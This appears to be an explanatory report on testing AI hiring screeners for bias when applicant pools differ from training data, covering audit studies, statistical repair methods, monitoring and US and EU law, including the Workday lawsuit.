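For a new applicant pool, the evaluator should run the matching test separately on CVs from each group. Suppose a screener gives domestic nurses' CVs an average score of 80 for a nursing job and 40 for an accounting job, but gives foreign nurses' CVs 65 and 60. It separates the two jobs well for domestic nurses but barely does so for foreign ones. A name test on the domestic CVs would not reveal this difference. Even if the screener passes the matching test for every group, it may still rank applicants badly within a profession, because telling a nurse from an accountant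 is much easier than telling a good nurse from an average one.

### Random variation and real bias

If a screener scores the same CV differently each time, the random variation can hide bias or be mistaken for it. In their November 2026 audit, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues measured this variation before testing for bias. They compared two general models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, with two decision models, JEV and Laya. A decision model returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, which makes it faster and usually cheaper.

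The researchers scored 572 real CVs for jobs in 11 occupations seven times without changing anything. They then added one line to each CV, either a name or a stated sex, ethnicity or region of origin, and scored it again. The table shows how often a CV dropped out of the top five for its job:

| | After a repeat with no changes | After adding a demographic line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
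| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |
| JEV | 2.9% | up to 8.2% |
| Laya | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |

The two columns are not quite comparable, because the repeats rescored every CV in a pool, while the demographic test rescored one CV and kept the other scores fixed. A fairer baseline would rescore one unchanged CV at a time. Even so, a single run of GPT-6 Luna is not enough to tell whether someone missed the shortlist because of their name.

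Neither general model's scores showed a statistically significant demographic effect. JEV's showed several, the largest being 0.37 points out of 100 in favour of candidates who stated an African origin over those who stated a North American one. JEV's scores vary so little between runs that the test could detect a tiny difference, while random variation could hide a similar difference in GPT-6 Luna's scores. The results therefore do not mean that JEV is more biased.

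Consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate either. Laya's scores never varied between runs, but on 1,759 pairs of CVs and job descriptions already labelled for fit, it scored a suitable CV above an unsuitable one 52% of the time, no better than chance. The other three models did so 63% to 65% of the time. At the cut-off the researchers chose, GPT-6.1 Sol rejected 54% of the suitable CVs. The labels record someone's judgement of fit rather than how people performed at work, so some of these disagreements may be errors in the labels.

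### Who is missing from the test CVs

The CVs used in audits like these can leave people out, just as training data can. Ul Haq and colleagues used only English CVs, two names per group for most comparisons, and names that a US or UK recruiter would associate with each group. They did not test for bias related to disability or religion, or to combinations such as sex and ethnicity. They say their results do not certify any model as fair for hiring, and they recommend auditing with real applicant data and repeating the audit after every model update.

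Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to make the test CVs more representative. They created 60,884 fictional CVs for five occupations by combining several sources of US population data:

1. Draw a person's sex, race, age, state and education from a national survey.
2. Estimate years of work experience from a long-running study of American households.
3. Choose a first name common for that sex and age, and a surname common for that race.
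4. Turn the result into a CV using fixed rules, with fictional schools.

In most audits, the male and female versions of a CV differ only in the name or a few other cues. In PopResume, men and women also differ in education and experience, as they do in the population. Yu and colleagues could therefore divide the effect of sex on a model's score into a part that comes through qualifications, a part that comes through proxies such as name and state, and a remaining direct effect.

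One study tested 120 combinations of model, occupation, CV format and protected trait. In six, the trait's direct and indirect effects on scores had opposite signs and cancelled out, so the average scores showed no gap. The effects may not cancel out for a different group of applicants. Suppose women in the test CVs have more education, which raises their average score by 3 points, but the model deducts 3 points for signs that a candidate is a woman, so the averages for men and women match. In a new pool where men and women have the same education, women would score 3 points lower on average.

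Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of 80 cases where the CV did not mention sex or race and had no photo. A model can respond only to what is in the CV, and the analysis sorted names and some other details into broad categories. Part of the supposedly direct effect may therefore come from details that those categories ignore.

The way the dataset was built also weakens some signals. First names depend on sex and age but not on race, so a Black woman gets a first name typical of all American women her age. A model that penalises distinctively Black first names would therefore show less racial bias on these CVs than on many real applicants' CVs.

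PopResume also represents only part of the US population. Yu and colleagues drew its profiles from people aged 18 to 44 who were employed when surveyed, which excludes anyone who was older, unemployed or at home with children. An employer that recruits parents returning to work could test its screener on all 60,884 CVs without including anyone who was out of work.

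## Repairing the system, limiting it or refusing it

An employer can sometimes repair a system that fails these tests, but the repair has to suit the cause. Giving more weight to under-represented records, for example, does not fix bad transcripts.

| Cause of the failure | Repair that may work | What the repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of applicants changed | Importance weighting | Training records of every kind of applicant |
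| The share of good performers changed | Recalculated scores | An estimate of the new share |
| The same application now predicts different performance | A missing feature, or training on local outcomes | People from the new pool who have done the job |
| The training data contain nobody similar | Local outcomes, with human review in the meantime | Hiring some people without a usable score |
| The labels are prejudiced | New labels | A fairer measure of performance |
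| The software misreads applicants | Better transcripts or CV conversion | The vendor's cooperation |
| Past recruiters held one group to a higher standard | Exploration bonuses | Interview time |

The wrong repair can make a hiring system worse. If managers underrate staff who have returned from parental leave, training the model on more ratings from the same managers will only make its penalty for career gaps more precise. The employer needs to train it on a different label, such as a direct measure of output.

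### Giving rare records more weight

Importance weighting changes how much each training record counts, so that the weighted training data have the same mix of applicants as the new pool. A record's weight is the share of applicants of its kind in the new pool divided by their share in the training data. This is the over-representation ratio from comparing training records with new applications.

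Suppose there are 950 training records from group A and 50 from group B, and the new pool is half A and half B. Each A record gets a weight of 0.53 (50% ÷ 95%) and each B record a weight of 10 (50% ÷ 5%). Each group then has a total weight of 500, so errors on B matter as much as errors on A when the computer fits the model.

The cost is that the model now depends heavily on 50 people. The effective sample size measures this loss:

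effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² ÷ 5,263, or about 190. The 1,000 weighted records therefore estimate an average about as precisely as 190 records drawn from the new pool would, with a margin of error 2.3 times as wide as 1,000 such records would give. A developer can limit this loss of precision by capping the weights. A cap of 5 raises the effective sample size to about 370, but B then accounts for a third of the total weight instead of half.

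The loss is greater for the hospital with 1,000 training records and ten nurses with foreign diplomas. Each of the ten gets a weight of 30, and the effective sample size falls to about 96. If one of them did badly because of an illness, the estimated success rate of foreign-trained nurses would fall by 10 points. Importance weighting requires overlap because, if the hospital had no such nurses on record, there would be nothing to multiply.

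Weighting also does not correct concept shift. In the example of parents returning to work, weighting the two groups equally produces the same line as a balanced sample, x + 1, and the model still underrates every parent by 1 point. Weighting helps most when a model is so simple that it can fit some kinds of applicant only at the expense of others. It would not change the call-centre model, which already has separate estimates for applicants with and without experience.

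Weighted estimates can also look more certain than they are, as some did in the 2026 tests of *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*.

The same weights can be used to estimate a model's accuracy on the new pool. If a model is correct for 80% of A and 60% of B, its accuracy is 79% on the training population and 70% when the results are weighted to match the new pool. An employer can ask a vendor for this estimate before any new applicant has done the job, although it is valid only if there is no concept shift.

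### Recalculating scores when fewer applicants are suitable

Label shift takes less work to repair. In the earlier example, a firm cut its pay and the share of good performers among its applicants fell from 50% to 20%. The model still gave everyone who passed a typing test a score of 0.78, or odds of 3.5:1. The odds that a randomly chosen applicant is a good performer have fallen from 1:1 to 1:4, so the firm divides the model's odds by 4. This gives 0.875:1, or a score of 0.47.

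The firm can estimate the share of good performers among the new applicants without hiring anyone. It knows that 70% of good performers and 20% of weak ones pass the test. If 30% of the new applicants pass, the share must be 20%, because 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%. This works only if the two pass rates have stayed the same. If the new applicants are used to a different keyboard layout, more of the good performers will fail, and the firm will underestimate their share.

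### Collecting local outcomes

To correct concept shift, an employer has to find out what the model is missing. Sometimes a better application form is enough, such as one that asks for total relevant experience instead of years of unbroken employment. Otherwise the employer has to hire people from the new pool and see how they perform.

The number of hires an employer needs to detect an error in a model's predictions depends on the size of the error. In the software firm's programme for returning parents, the model predicts that 30% of people with a two-year career gap will perform well, and the true figure is 60%. The firm has an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large after about 20 hires. If the model had predicted 50%, the firm would need about 200 hires for the same chance. A small employer can therefore discover that a model is badly wrong about a new group, but it may never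 hire enough people to tell whether the model is slightly wrong.

The firm should choose these recruits at random from everyone who meets the minimum requirements. If it hires only those who impress its interviewers, it creates a new selective labels problem.

Census tests by Zeng and colleagues showed that local data help most where concept shift is strongest. Rated interview answers are quicker to collect than performance records, but a model trained on them learns only to reproduce the raters' scores.

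The main drawback is the wait for performance ratings, which may take a year. Some of the people hired will also turn out to be unsuitable. The employer can apply what it learns to a whole site. If recruits at a new branch consistently perform 3 points better than the model predicts, the employer can lower the branch's cut-off by 3 points for every applicant, whatever their sex or ethnicity.

### Training for the worst-served group

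Ordinary training minimises the average error. Training can instead minimise the error of whichever group has the largest error. In the example of the shared line, the model x + c is wrong by c for group A and by 2 − c for group B. The larger error is smallest at c = 1, when both groups are off by 1.

| Average squared error | Ordinary line, x + 0.1 | Worst-group line, x + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of applicants from B | 0.19 | 1 |
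| 50% from B | 1.81 | 1 |
| All from B | 3.61 | 1 |

The worst-group line is less accurate for the original applicants, but it offers some protection if the mix of applicants changes. Unlike importance weighting, it does not require the developer to know how the mix will change. Its predictions are still wrong for everyone, because it uses no information about what distinguishes the groups.

The method protects only groups that the developer has identified and labelled. It would not help refugees who were never in the training data. It can also focus too much on a small group whose error is large by chance.

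*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) tested the method outside hiring, on two image tasks and one language task, and found that the results depended on how the networks were trained. Large networks can fit every training record almost perfectly, which leaves the method almost no training error to reduce in the worst-served group. When the researchers also limited this fitting, by penalising large weights more heavily or stopping training early, accuracy for that group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points.

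### Keeping selection rates equal under unknown shifts

Some methods try to make fairness survive a change that the developer cannot describe in advance. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, start from an inequality for the gap between two groups' average scores:

new gap ≤ old gap + change in A's average + change in B's average

If A averages 50 and B averages 48 in training, and these averages change by at most 3 and 4 points respectively in the new pool, the gap there is at most 9 points (2 + 3 + 4). The developer can reduce the training gap directly but has no data on the two changes.

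The researchers prove that a distribution shift affects the training error in the same way as some change to the model's weights. Their method, weight perturbation, uses small changes to the weights as a substitute for unknown shifts:

1. Find the small change in the weights that raises A's average score the most, then do the same for B.
2. Add these two increases to the quantity the computer minimises, along with the ordinary error and the old gap.
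3. Update the model and repeat.

The finished model should have average scores that stay nearly the same when its weights change slightly. Jiang and colleagues tested it on census data with a simulated shift. These are some of the results for predicting income:

| | Older data: accuracy | Older data: gap | Newer data: accuracy | Newer data: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.1% | 15.1 points | 78.0% | 3.5 points |
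| Standard fairness penalty | 80.6% | 3.8 points | 77.8% | 2.3 points |
| Weight perturbation | 78.8% | 0.4 points | 74.2% | 1.8 points |

On the older data, the standard penalty achieved most of the improvement and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. On the newer data, weight perturbation lowered accuracy by another 3.6 points while narrowing the gap by less than half a point. An employer would need a strong reason to accept that trade-off.

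The proof shows that each shift corresponds to some change in the weights, but it doesn't show that the change is small enough for the method to cover. A narrow gap also isn't evidence that the scores are right.

In both Jiang and colleagues' comparison and the 2026 comparison of fairness methods across eight states, each team reports that its own method usually does best. Neither comparison used hiring data, so an employer should test these methods on its own applicants before relying on them.

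### Separate cut-offs for each group

If a model underrates a group by a known amount, the simplest correction is to lower the cut-off for that group. In the shared-line example, cut-offs of 5.1 for A and 3.1 for B would make every decision correct without changing the model.

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers since 1991 from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Parents returning to work are not on that list, but most of them are women, so an employer would need legal advice before giving them a separate cut-off. The law is less settled on fairness penalties during training, which pymetrics and HireVue used, because the finished model applies one formula and one cut-off to everyone.

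Separate cut-offs can also backfire. Kallus and Zhou show that equalising recommendation rates among past hires this way can create a gap in the full applicant pool. The employer would need outcomes from a reasonably representative sample to know which way to move the cut-offs, and with such a sample it could often find the missing feature instead.

### Sending unfamiliar applicants to a person

The employer can also stop the system from scoring applicants who are poorly represented in its training data, using the comparison of applicant pools to identify them. A hospital could send a recruiter every application of a kind that is more than ten times as common in the new pool as in the training data. In the earlier example, this rule would cover the 150 nurses with foreign diplomas. Reading their applications would take 25 hours at ten minutes each.

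A model can give a very high score to someone unlike anyone in its training data, so its score is not a safe way to decide which applicants need review.

A separate route for unfamiliar applicants can put them at a disadvantage. If the hospital invites high scorers to interviews on Monday and recruiters don't finish reading the other applications until Friday, the interview places may be gone. The hospital should keep the places open until the reading is done. It can also mix some familiar applications into the recruiters' pile and hide all scores, to check whether recruiters judge both kinds of applicant by the same standard.

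The reason for reviewing an application should be a feature that matters for the job, such as an unfamiliar diploma. Sending all applicants of one ethnicity to a separate process would treat them differently because of their ethnicity.

Whether people correct the software depends on how much time they have. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on jobs with fewer applications, in which applicants ranked in the bottom half still reached the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. Recruiters therefore sometimes depart from a ranking, but these figures don't measure whether they were right to do so.

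### Human screening as the alternative

An employer that refuses a system usually goes back to recruiters who skim CVs, and they have prejudices too. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 of the largest US companies. The companies contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively White names. The recruiters in Li and colleagues' study also chose Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews less often than other applicants.

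Recruiters also learn from the applicants they have seen. One who has read thousands of domestic CVs and three from Nigeria has little evidence for judging Nigerian applicants, just like a model trained on the same mix. But a recruiter who has time can look up a university, phone a former employer or ask the applicant what a job title means.

Mistakes by recruiters at different companies are also less likely to affect the same person. When Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the data from those 83,000 applications, the share of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. In the pymetrics data it was higher. In the researchers' simulations, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Forty-two of the pymetrics models screened applicants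 for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one of these models was rejected at every company that used it.

To find out whether the system screens a particular applicant pool better than recruiters do, an employer can have both judge the same new applicants separately, then hire some whom each would have rejected. If recruiters pick out 55% of the good performers and the system picks out 60%, and both choose the same number of weak ones, the system is the better screener even though it misses 40% of the good performers. A structured interview may well be better than either, but it costs far more per applicant than a quick look at a CV.

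### A decision rule

A reasonable rule is to let the system reject people only when evidence from the new applicant pool supports its scores. The evaluator should set the thresholds before seeing any results, since an employer that has already paid for the software will be tempted to adjust them.

| Evidence about the new pool | Decision |
|---|---|
| Scores predict performance similarly in every large group at the planned cut-off, and at least as well as current screening | Use |
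| Overlap is good and the software reads applications correctly, but nobody has done the job yet | Restricted use: the system may recommend people but not reject them |
| The training data lack some job-related kinds of applicant | Restricted use: people review those applications |
| Scores work in every group, but the impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is significant | Restricted use while the employer looks for an equally good method with a smaller gap |
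| Scores do not separate good performers from weak ones in one group | Refuse for that job |
| The vendor supplies no data and allows no test | Refuse |

A test with too few applicants to detect a serious disparity does not count as a pass.

If scores fail for one ethnic group, the employer should stop using them for everyone who applies for that job. Keeping them for the other groups would mean choosing a person's selection procedure by ethnicity. The decision is harder in a case like the earlier trial, where the system could tell good performers from weak ones among the usual applicants but not among the new ones. If the new applicants come through a separate recruitment programme, the employer can drop the system for that programme and keep it elsewhere. If both groups apply through the same channel, the employer has to give up a score that works well for the usual applicants.

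Restricted use takes a lot of staff time when the applicant pool is large. For an average position, pymetrics recommended against roughly 1,000 applicants, and reading their applications at five minutes each would take about 83 hours. The restriction is also less effective if the recommended applicants fill all the interview slots. The employer should reserve some slots for people the system did not recommend. It should also set a date for deciding whether to extend the system's use, based on when it expects to have enough outcomes to decide.

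### What to monitor

The applicant pool keeps changing after the decision. An employer can track the share of applications that are unlike the training data, which gives the earliest warning because it doesn't require data on outcomes. The employer should also track selection rates for each group and position, and check a sample of transcripts or converted CVs whenever the vendor changes the software. If the screener is built on a language model, the employer should test it again whenever the model version, prompt or company description changes.

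Frequent testing produces false alarms. If an employer runs a test every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and the months are independent, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The employer can require stronger evidence each time, by lowering the threshold from 5% to about 0.4%, or wait to test until there are enough applicants to make the result informative.

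Selection rates don't show how many qualified people the system rejects, so recruiters should also read a random sample of rejected applications. Suppose they read 50 of the 1,000 rejected applications for one position and would have interviewed 10 of those applicants. The system then made about 200 mistaken rejections by their estimate, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 90 to 310. The estimate rests on recruiters' judgement rather than job performance, but if it doubles from one year to the next, something has probably changed. The employer can also interview these 10 people, hire the best of them, and use the results to train the next version of the model, which would otherwise have no outcomes for applicants the system rejected.

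The employer should compare scores with performance again as new recruits receive ratings. It also needs to decide in advance what would make it suspend the system, such as a significant impact ratio below 0.8 in any position, and who has the authority to suspend it.

### US federal law

Under Title VII, an employer can be liable for disparate impact if a neutral-looking procedure disadvantages a group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. According to the law firm Ogletree, once a plaintiff shows this effect, the employer must prove that the procedure is related to the job in question and consistent with business necessity. Evidence about other jobs or other applicants may not be enough.

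The Uniform Guidelines, which contain the federal 0.8 threshold, let an employer borrow a validity study from another employer or a test publisher on certain conditions. The study must clearly show that the procedure is valid, and job analyses must show that people in both jobs perform substantially the same major tasks. The study should also examine fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that makes up a significant part of the borrowing employer's labour market. The borrowing employer cannot rely on the study if other differences are likely to affect validity or fairness significantly.

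These conditions address much of the problem of a new applicant pool. But an employer with too few people to examine fairness itself may, for the time being, use a study that did not examine it. This large exception often covers groups that have just begun to apply.

The federal government now opposes the approach behind the Guidelines. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but no final rule appears to have come out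 by early December.

Rescinding the Guidelines would not change Title VII. Ogletree notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, but employers would lose the accepted way to defend against them. Courts might still find the Guidelines persuasive, so the firm advises employers to keep their validation records.

The dispute is partly about how employers respond to the risk of a disparate-impact claim. The Justice Department fears that they will start to make decisions by race. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Commission, defends disparate-impact law as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated systems. She argues that any screening tool should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. An employer can check this by testing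 the tool's validity on its new applicants, without setting targets for any group.

### New York City's audits

New York City requires an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools within the year before their use. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not have to cover age, disability or validity, and the law sets no pass mark.

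The rules the city adopted in 2023 allow an audit to pool data from several employers. An employer can rely on such an audit if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. An employer adopting a tool can thus meet the requirement with figures that include none of its own applicants. Pooling can also hide gaps in individual jobs, so the published ratio is a poor substitute for testing each job.

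### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing distribution shift directly. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the law's high-risk uses. The text of the law, in the Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and test data for such systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", including of the people employers will use the systems on. The data must also take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. Developers must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

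A vendor selling to Irish hospitals therefore could not rely on the size of its American dataset alone. But the article sets no minimum number of records for a group and no test of whether data from one country suit another.

The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had come out.

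The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. The original law let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to employers that use the systems. An employer whose applicants differ from the vendor's may now have a legal basis for checking for bias against ethnic groups it could not otherwise identify.

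### The Workday case

The best-known US lawsuit over AI hiring concerns Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that it discriminated against him as a Black, disabled man over 40 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

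On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers made the decisions, and that the disputed features came from two companies, used different training data and had different settings for each customer. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people, and that applicants also reported rejection or silence from employers that had not switched those features on. The last point is weak evidence by itself, because two systems can both reject people but at different rates.

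The Workday case is about who is liable and whether applicants can sue together. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday had to hand over do not include it, so even plaintiffs with access to company records may be unable to measure a gap for the group with the largest claim. The court has not found that the software discriminated, or that differences between applicants and training data caused any harm. The next hearing is on 9 March 2027.
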